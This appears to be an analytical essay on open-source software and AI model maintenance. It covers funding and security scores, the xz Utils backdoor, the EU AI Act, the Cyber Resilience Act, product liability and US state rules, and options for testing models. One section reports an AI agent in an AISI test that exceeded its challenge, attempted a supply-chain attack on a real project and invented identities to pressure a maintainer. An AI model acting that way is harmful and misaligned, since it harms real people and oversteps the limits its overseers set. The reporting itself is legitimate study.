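*O$$ Security* (DFRLab, 2024), a study by the research lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, used automatic tools rather than relying on maintainers' own descriptions. It examined the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two large collections of open-source software, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. One tool searched for signs of funding, such as donations through GitHub or payments from Tidelift. Another, the OpenSSF Scorecard, rated each project's visible security practices from 0 to 10.

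| Source of funding | Average score, Python | Average score, npm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub donations to a main contributor | 5.52 | 4.31 |
| GitHub donations to the project's organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |
| Open Collective, a fundraising site | 6.36 | 5.42 |

Funded Python projects scored 0.41 points higher than unfunded ones, a modest but statistically significant difference. In npm, funded projects did no better overall. Donations to organisations were associated with higher scores in both Python and npm, but donations to individuals made little or no difference, perhaps because many individual donations are tiny. One sponsor told Shimada and colleagues that he gave a dollar a month.

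Almost all the difference in Python comes from projects with several funders. The 214 projects with one funder scored 5.25, barely above the unfunded ones, but the 60 with two scored 6.41. Several funders may give a project enough money to free up a maintainer's time. Funders may also be attracted to large, well-run projects. DFRLab gives the same breakdown for npm, but its figures are inconsistent. They imply 1,337 project-funder pairings, while the counts for each type of funding total 877.

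DFRLab says it can't tell whether money improved security or secure projects attracted money, because it measured both at a single point in time. The Scorecard also measures practices rather than outcomes. A project gains points for a security policy, which Tidelift requires, if the file has the name the tool checks for, but an expensive audit that finds and removes a dangerous flaw may not raise the project's score.

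A 2023 Tidelift study described by DFRLab gives better evidence that funding comes before higher scores. Tidelift paid 26 projects specifically to raise their scores, which rose steadily over twenty months while those of other projects stayed level or fell. The sample is small, and Tidelift described the comparison group only vaguely. Even so, it is plausible that maintainers will do a listed task when paid for it, but less certain that they will do more security work when given money to spend as they like. In DFRLab's data, all four types of funding were associated with higher scores in Python, but in npm only donations to organisations and money from Open Collective were.

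### How a tired volunteer let in the xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of programs for compressing files that comes with most versions of Linux. For years a Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone and without pay. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful patches. The next year several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow and that the project needed a new maintainer. In June 2022 Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that "this is an unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

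Jia Tan became a co-maintainer who could publish releases, and in February 2024 published one containing a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. On some Linux systems it let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Jia Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as test files and put the instruction that activated it in the release package but not in the public code repository.

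Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to xz Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the most widely used stable versions of Linux had adopted the release. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Investigators suspect that whoever used the Jia Tan name also controlled the accounts that complained, since those accounts had almost no history elsewhere and soon disappeared.

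The attackers were able to exploit Collin's exhaustion because he needed help and only one person seemed willing to give it. A salary might have let him work on the project during the day, or a grant might have paid for a second maintainer he could meet in person. But money would not have cured his illness, and a well-paid maintainer could also come to trust someone who had sent good patches for months.

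Several of the practices that paid maintainers follow more often would not have stopped the attack. Signed releases show who published a file, but Jia Tan was authorized to sign them. Requiring two people to review each change offers little protection when a project has only two maintainers and one is the attacker. Verifying new contributors addresses the problem more directly, though a patient attacker with a convincing record might still pass. Only 13% of the maintainers in Tidelift's survey had a formal process for doing so.

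Freund's discovery of the xz Utils backdoor isn't clear evidence in favour of either paid or unpaid work. His job gave him the time and equipment to notice a small delay, but nobody had assigned him to inspect xz Utils. He could trace the delay to the backdoor partly because the software was open source.

Tidelift found that 66% of the maintainers it surveyed trusted changes from outsiders less because of the attack, and 37% trusted their fellow maintainers less. One respondent wanted to check newcomers more carefully but feared scaring them away. A project that already has too few people risks losing help it needs if it treats newcomers with suspicion.

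### An AI agent that pressed a maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried a similar attack on another open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents a cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual protections against misuse.

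In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that the real target will later install. Scientific American reports that it researched an open-source project's maintainers and invented online identities to pressure one of them. The maintainer noticed the code was malicious and refused to approve it. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, dates the activity to 25 to 28 July and says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

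Jia Tan had contributed to xz Utils for more than two years before the backdoor appeared, while the agent's whole attempt took four days at most. The short timescale probably made it easier to refuse, because the maintainer had not come to rely on the agent's help. But attempts this quick are also easy to repeat. If each one has a chance *q* of success and they are independent, then

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

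If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. To prevent any success, maintainers would have to refuse every time, even when they are tired.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI also adds to maintainers' work by finding real flaws. Zhou, who manages funding for open-source projects at Amazon Web Services, reports that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source vulnerabilities AI had recently found had patches. She gives no source for the figure, and some of the flaws may have been too new to have been fixed or too minor to be urgent.

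Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data that runs on roughly thirty billion devices. In spring 2026 he wrote that vulnerability reports were arriving four to five times as often as two years earlier, at more than one a day. In 2025, maintainers had mostly complained about worthless AI-generated reports, but many of the new reports were good, so Stenberg had to investigate them.

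The effect on a volunteer would be severe. If reports arrive at a steady rate, then

weekly growth in the backlog = reports per week − (hours available ÷ hours per report).

Suppose that seven security reports arrive each week and each takes three hours to check, fix and disclose. Even if a maintainer spends all of her ten hours a week on them, she can deal with only about 3.3, so the backlog grows by about 3.7 a week, or 190 a year.

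Even a paid maintainer like Stenberg can fall behind. In 2019 he joined wolfSSL, a company that sells support for curl. He announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026, though customers with a support contract could still get help in an emergency. Money can therefore affect whose problems a maintainer solves first, as well as how many. A study of the programming tool Eclipse, cited by Shimada and colleagues, found that developers replied sooner to bug reports from users who displayed a donor's badge.

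Companies have responded with grants. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security under the Linux Foundation, has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million since 2022. In March 2026 seven companies added $12.5 million in a single round. Although this would be a lot for one project, dividing it equally among the 2,000 packages in the Atlantic Council's study would give each a one-time payment of only $6,250.

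Alpha-Omega has paid for some work that benefits many projects at once. One grant pays Mike Fiedler to work on PyPI's security. The site had offered two-factor login since 2019, but adoption stalled for years. After Fiedler organised a gradual rollout, every account that publishes packages there adopted it. Another grant pays Seth Larson, who wrote a standard for listing the components inside Python packages, so that users can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. That work required meetings during business hours, when most volunteers are at their jobs.

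Zhou concludes that paying people turns money into security. She has an interest in this conclusion, since she runs this kind of funding and Alpha-Omega republished her post. Her examples are still persuasive evidence that the work needs someone with enough time. But Fiedler also had the platform's authority. A volunteer with no power over PyPI's rules could have spent as many hours asking half a million projects to change their login settings, with much less effect.

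### How LAION repaired its dataset

Most evidence on repairing AI models and datasets comes from individual cases. The best known involves LAION, a German non-profit that relies largely on volunteers. In March 2022 it published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, reported 3,226 entries in LAION's dataset that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION had filtered the data before release, but its filters missed these links. LAION withdrew the whole dataset as soon as the findings became public.

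Possessing such material is a crime in most countries, so LAION couldn't repair the list by looking through the suspect pictures. It relied on two charities that keep records of known abuse images, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. They gave LAION lists of links and hashes, which are short codes that identify a file without showing its contents. LAION compared these with its own data and removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.5 million. The Stanford group had found 1,008 of them. Many of the removed links were probably already dead. Human Rights Watch, which had found links to family photographs of identifiable children, also advised on the repair.

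LAION published the corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. A large company with its own child-safety staff might have corrected the dataset faster or caught the material before release. But the case doesn't show that companies' datasets are cleaner, because Thiel could inspect LAION-5B only after LAION published it, and outsiders can't check a dataset that a company keeps secret.

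The repair also couldn't fix everything that people had made from the old list. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on part of LAION's data, and copies of it still circulate. LAION advised anyone with an old copy of the dataset, or a smaller dataset derived from it, to delete any entries that aren't in the new version, but it has no way to check whether they did.

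## What duties should depend on whether a project is commercial

A company that sells software can budget for repairs and pass the cost on to its customers, but a volunteer who gives software away can't. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have given certain projects lighter duties. Most of their rules depend on whether the developer makes money from the model, how large the developer is, or how capable the model may be, and hardly any depend on why someone built it.

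### The EU AI Act's exemption for open models

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose, with some exceptions, if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ calculations to train, which is roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

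Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results, and tell downstream developers what the model can and can't do. They must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. An open-source release can exempt them from all of these duties except the copyright policy and the data summary. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models, but this is a poor reason to drop the test records, because no one can tell from a model's weights which tests its developer ran.

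To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The developer also can't monetise the model. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, summarises what the Commission's 2025 guidelines count as monetisation. A model is not free in this sense if access depends on:

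- paying a fee;
- buying something else from the developer, such as support or training;
- viewing advertisements on the developer's platform;
- handing over personal data.

Uploading a model to a public repository doesn't count by itself.

These conditions can penalise cautious developers. Under a strict reading, the rule on personal data might disqualify a developer who asks for an email address before each download, as Swiss AI does for Apertus. A developer can also lose the exemption by using a responsible-use licence, though the guidelines allow narrow restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights.

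Some developers don't need the exemption because they aren't providers at all. A model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product rules, whether an activity is commercial depends on how regularly someone supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions, which are the closest these rules come to a test of motive. Occasional supply by hobbyists or charities normally doesn't count, but a charity can still act commercially.

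The Act also excludes models made solely for scientific research. The Hugging Face guide applies this exclusion to models that academics and non-profits release as scientific artefacts, which may be too broad a reading. The European Commission (2025) lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and a developer can't ensure that the people who download a model use it only for science.

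The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, even if they give it away. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules.

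A separate clause covers complete AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model. The version in force since July, reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts systems under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the Act's transparency rules.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and its stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. Manufacturers must assess risks before selling a product and normally handle its vulnerabilities for at least five years. Most duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes this as a 24-hour reporting duty.

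The manufacturers' rules do not apply to free and open-source software that nobody monetises. The Act created a new category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains a widely used library is a typical example. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws and severe incidents, but the European Commission notes that they face no administrative fines.

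It is less clear when stewards must start reporting. TechTarget includes them among those who must report from September 2026, while Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the duty only for manufacturers. A foundation would be wise to assume that the duty already applies to it.

Orrick also summarises the Commission's guidance of July 2026, which isn't binding but settles many practical questions:

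- The people responsible for free software are those who publish it and control its releases. Someone who only contributes code is not responsible.
- A donation link doesn't make a project commercial, even if donations exceed its costs. Donations that users must in effect make to get the software do.
- Selling optional support or training doesn't make the free software commercial.
- If a company offers a free version alongside a nearly identical paid one, it has only a steward's duties for the free version. An individual who does the same has none for the free version.

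The law exempts donations that a developer accepts without intending to make a profit. Officials can't observe that intention, so the Commission's guidance has them check whether people can get the software without paying.

### Who pays when software injures someone

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but the person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers software placed on the market after 8 December 2026, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

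As in the AI Act, a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. According to the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial.

Commercial suppliers can't avoid liability with a disclaimer, although open-source licences usually contain one. They are also liable for a missing safety update if supplying it was within their control. A company that builds a faulty free component into its product is liable for the resulting damage, so an injured customer may have someone to sue even when the component's author is exempt.

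The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so someone who can prove that a volunteer was careless may still win damages.

### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

American state laws base duties first on capability. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of a law that applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. All such developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

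A developer has more duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised this threshold from $100 million and dropped independent audits to address opponents' concerns. The threshold is therefore partly a political compromise, and a model does not change when its developer's revenue passes it.

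New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the New York act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that do academic research, while California's law does not. Therefore, if a university and a charity in New York trained identical models for the same reasons, only the charity would have to comply.

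| Rule | Motive | Money | Legal form | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, open general-purpose models | The supplier's intentions are one factor, and pure research is exempt | Monetising the model ends the exemption | No effect | Systemic risk ends the exemption |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Officials infer it from how the developer takes money | Monetised software has full duties | Only organisations can be stewards | No effect on the exemption |
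| Product Liability Directive | At most, a factor in what counts as commercial | Depends on commercial activity, even without a price | No effect | No effect |
| California's SB 53 | No effect | Revenue above $500 million adds duties | No effect | Applies above 10²⁶ calculations |
| New York's RAISE Act | No effect | Revenue above $500 million adds duties | Universities doing research are exempt | Applies above 10²⁶ calculations |

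A student who publishes one free model to get a job and a classmate who does it for praise would almost certainly have the same duties under all five. This is sensible because a regulator can't reliably tell their motives apart.

### The case for lighter duties

The most obvious argument for making duties depend on whether a project is commercial is that volunteers have less time to comply. If a new rule takes 80 hours to comply with, a volunteer who has ten hours a week for a project would do nothing else on it for two months. A company with 20 employees would lose two weeks of one person's time and could recover the cost from customers.

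Legal risk also weighs more heavily on an individual than on a company. A one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay €500,000 costs €500 on average. A company can insure against it, but an uninsured volunteer could lose her home, so she may well abandon a safe and useful project. The European Commission's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022) similarly explain that its original proposal for the new liability rules excluded non-commercial software to avoid hampering innovation or research. This chilling effect is hard to measure because people who never start a project leave no record.

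People who argue from public benefit add that volunteers keep little of the value they create. If a model saves its users a million euros a year, a company that sells access to it might collect a tenth of that and would accept a €20,000 compliance bill. A volunteer who collects nothing would probably stop rather than pay it, and the users would lose those savings.

All these arguments depend on the duty in question. Publishing a contact address takes minutes and would deter hardly anyone. Some projects also ought to be deterred. Someone who makes image adapters that imitate real people without their consent may charge nothing, and an exemption for unpaid work would protect that person as well as a volunteer translator. Companies also release useful models for free, so public benefit is not limited to projects without income. A model may also injure people who do not benefit from it.

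### The case against lighter duties

The strongest argument against exempting non-commercial projects is that their models can do the same harm as commercial ones. If a company and a volunteer publish the same weights, an attacker can do the same things with either copy, and someone injured by the model is no better off because a volunteer published it.

Defenders of the exemptions can reply that the most capable models don't get them. The AI Act's open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk, and California's reporting duties apply above a compute threshold, however much the developer earns. But compute thresholds mostly apply to the original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. California's definition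 of a frontier developer also depends on how much compute the person has used. New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended law doesn't.

California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous enough to need more rules. For now, a hobbyist can modify a very capable open model without taking on any of its developer's duties. Imposing those duties on him would achieve little if he is anonymous and wants to remove the safeguards. Requiring the original developer to test modified versions of the model before releasing its weights would be more effective.

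Critics also worry that companies will use free releases to avoid duties. A chip maker could try to sell more chips by publishing a model under an open licence. Access to the model wouldn't depend on buying anything, so the release would probably keep the AI Act's exemption even though the motive was profit. The French consultancy inno3 argues that the Act's undemanding definition of open source invites "open washing", in which companies call a model open but restrict its use or withhold what others would need to reproduce it.

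Existing laws already limit how far a company can avoid commercial duties by giving software away or moving its work into a separate organization. The Cyber Resilience Act can treat free software as commercial if its developer uses it to make money from other products, and the liability directive covers free products supplied as part of a business. California counts affiliates' revenue toward its revenue threshold, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. An independent charity that the company funds but doesn't control would not be an affiliate. Regulators would have to check who controls the charity's releases as well as who pays for them.

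### One model from three developers

Suppose someone fine-tunes an open-weight assistant with 8 billion parameters to answer household questions in Danish. A year later, a user reports that it recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. The response to that report depends on who released the assistant.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would fall on none of the three developers considered here. A common estimate of training compute is

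compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

so if the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it took about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. That makes it general-purpose, but it is far below the threshold for systemic risk and 139 times below California's and New York's. Fine-tuning it leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so

share of original compute = fine-tuning tokens / original training tokens.

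With 100 million tokens of Danish text, the share is 1 in 150,000. The developer would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the Commission's one-third threshold.

#### An unpaid group

Eight volunteers publish the weights for free under an ordinary open-source licence, with a link for donations. They have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and would normally be exempt from the liability directive. They still have to obey criminal law, negligence law and the platform's content policy.

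The volunteers can do more testing than one might expect. Reading 1,000 answers at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, or four hours per volunteer, and a basic attempt to fine-tune the model for harm is inexpensive. Their knowledge of Danish helps, but they may not know which chemicals are dangerous together.

After a year, nobody is required to fix the fault. A volunteer who still checks the account can add a warning, withdraw the model or retrain it cheaply. If nobody checks it, a report of the fault may go unanswered while people keep downloading the model.

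#### A university laboratory on a grant

The laboratory, which releases the model as part of a research project, probably has much the same duties as the volunteers, since public funding doesn't by itself make a free release commercial. Open Source For You reports that the Cyber Resilience Act guidance distinguishes voluntary donations, sponsorship and public funding from commercial activity. The laboratory's duties could change if it charged companies for access. Because it is part of an organisation, it could also become a steward if it gave lasting support to software that companies build into products, but a single release with no plan for upkeep would be unlikely to count.

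A grant can pay for native speakers, a chemist and a researcher to design the tests. Reading 20,000 answers at two minutes each would take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. This is realistic only if the grant application included the cost.

A university laboratory may be no better at fixing faults than volunteers once its grant has ended and the researcher who understood the model has taken another job. The university can still withdraw the model, but unless the funder required maintenance, no particular person has to retrain it.

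#### A company selling hosted access

The company runs the model on its own servers and charges a monthly fee. The AI Act's transparency rules require it to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly doesn't apply, because software that users only access remotely is not a product under that law, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The act's five-year support rule would apply if the company sold an app that customers installed on their phones.

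The European Union's liability directive covers hosted software. One of its recitals treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so a customer who breathed the gas could claim for her injury. The company might argue that the advice was information, which is not a product, and that the software had worked. Courts would have to decide whether dangerous advice makes a chatbot defective, but the risk of losing gives the company a reason to act.

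The company can also pay for regular tests and outside specialists, and it may notice the fault in complaints before anyone is hurt. Once it corrects the model on its servers, every customer gets the new version and no old copies remain in use. If the company fails, the service usually ends with it. The volunteers and the university can't correct or withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

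The injured user's rights therefore differ across the three cases, even though the product was equally capable of injuring someone in each. The company's greater liability is reasonable, since it earns money from the model and can correct it. But testing the product before release was equally valuable in all three cases.

Commercial status is a good basis for duties that require steady income, such as providing years of support and paying compensation without proof of fault. But a dangerous model should be tested before release whether or not the project is commercial. If the developer can't afford the tests, someone else should run them or the model should stay private. Duties that take almost no money or effort, such as stating which tests were run and giving a working contact address, could apply to every developer whose model is widely used.

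### Who could do the work instead

#### Sponsors and companies that use free software

The Cyber Resilience Act already assigns some of the work of checking free software to companies that can pay for it. A manufacturer must take due care to check any free software it builds into a product, so a company that earns money from a volunteer's code can't simply blame the volunteer. The same approach could work for AI models if companies paid for repairs as well as reporting faults. Otherwise, maintainers could get even more reports that they have no time to deal with.

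Sponsors can pay for specific tests or a maintainer's hours. Paying for listed tasks is probably more effective than giving a project general funds, judging by Tidelift's experience with security practices. To protect the maintainers' independence, sponsors should commit the money before the results are known and have no power over publication.

Mozilla describes a project with several kinds of funding. Mozilla put in the first $5 million for a free set of tools, with built-in access controls, to help organisations run open models themselves. The Canadian research institute Mila leads the technical work, the Canadian government supports it, and the computer maker Hypertec has promised $1 million for the first year. That money is also for installations on Hypertec's own hardware. Such tools could make models safer in use, but they don't replace tests of the models.

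#### Platforms that screen uploads

Hugging Face and similar sites could check models before making them public. They have the authority to refuse a file, which volunteers and sponsors lack. Under the Commission's AI Act guidelines, the person who uploads a model remains its provider, so the developer would still have the same duties if the platform screened the model.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of Hugging Face's 3 million models is harmful, and that an automatic check catches 95% of harmful models but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It would correctly flag 2,850 models and wrongly flag almost 60,000, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be right. Reviewing each warning for five minutes would take about 5,200 hours in total. Hugging Face could afford the staff to do that, but five minutes isn't long enough to judge a difficult case.

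Platforms could reserve thorough tests for popular models, since fewer than 3,000 have accounted for about half of all downloads. By the time a model is popular, though, many copies already exist. A reasonable compromise would be a quick check of every upload and thorough tests for models that are very capable or spreading fast. Some uploaders would move to sites that don't screen, but their models would be harder to find.

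#### Shared tests and public money

Much of the cost of testing lies in designing the tests. If a set of tests costs *F* to develop and *c* to run on each model, then for *n* models

cost per model = *F*/*n* + *c*.

If the tests cost $500,000 to develop and $500 per model to run, testing ten models would cost $50,500 per model, while testing 2,875 would cost about $674 per model. A shared testing service would therefore help small developers most. It would also produce comparable results, which model cards rarely do.

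Governments are natural funders of such a service, because everyone can use the tests and no single company has much reason to pay for them. California's law created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that, according to the Assembly analysis, would support research and safety testing. Besides computing power, a volunteer group would need specialists to interpret the results and some assurance that requesting a test wouldn't lead to punishment for what it found.

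A testing service can't stop a release unless someone gives it that power. Public funders could give it that power through grant conditions, even for projects exempt from the law. For example, they could hold back 10% of a grant until the developer had published the test results and named someone to answer fault reports for two years. On a €200,000 grant, that would reserve €20,000 for work that researchers might otherwise leave until the money had run out.

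#### Named successors

Developers could also name a successor before release, in case they lose interest or fall ill. A successor with access only to the project's page could still answer reports, add a warning or withdraw a faulty version. These tasks take little time and no computing power, whereas retraining the model would also require money.

The choice of successor matters, since the backdoor in xz Utils came from someone a tired maintainer had accepted as a partner. An established organisation is a safer successor than a helpful stranger. A steward is a useful model because it can keep a project going without owning it or having written it. OpenSSF, an open-source security group that publishes a guide for stewards, includes security planning and vulnerability reporting among stewards' responsibilities.

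No foundation could adopt every abandoned model on Hugging Face, and most would not be worth the trouble. Platforms could ask for a successor only after a model passes a certain number of downloads. If neither the developer nor the successor answered a serious report within, say, 30 days, the platform could mark the model as unmaintained and stop recommending it.
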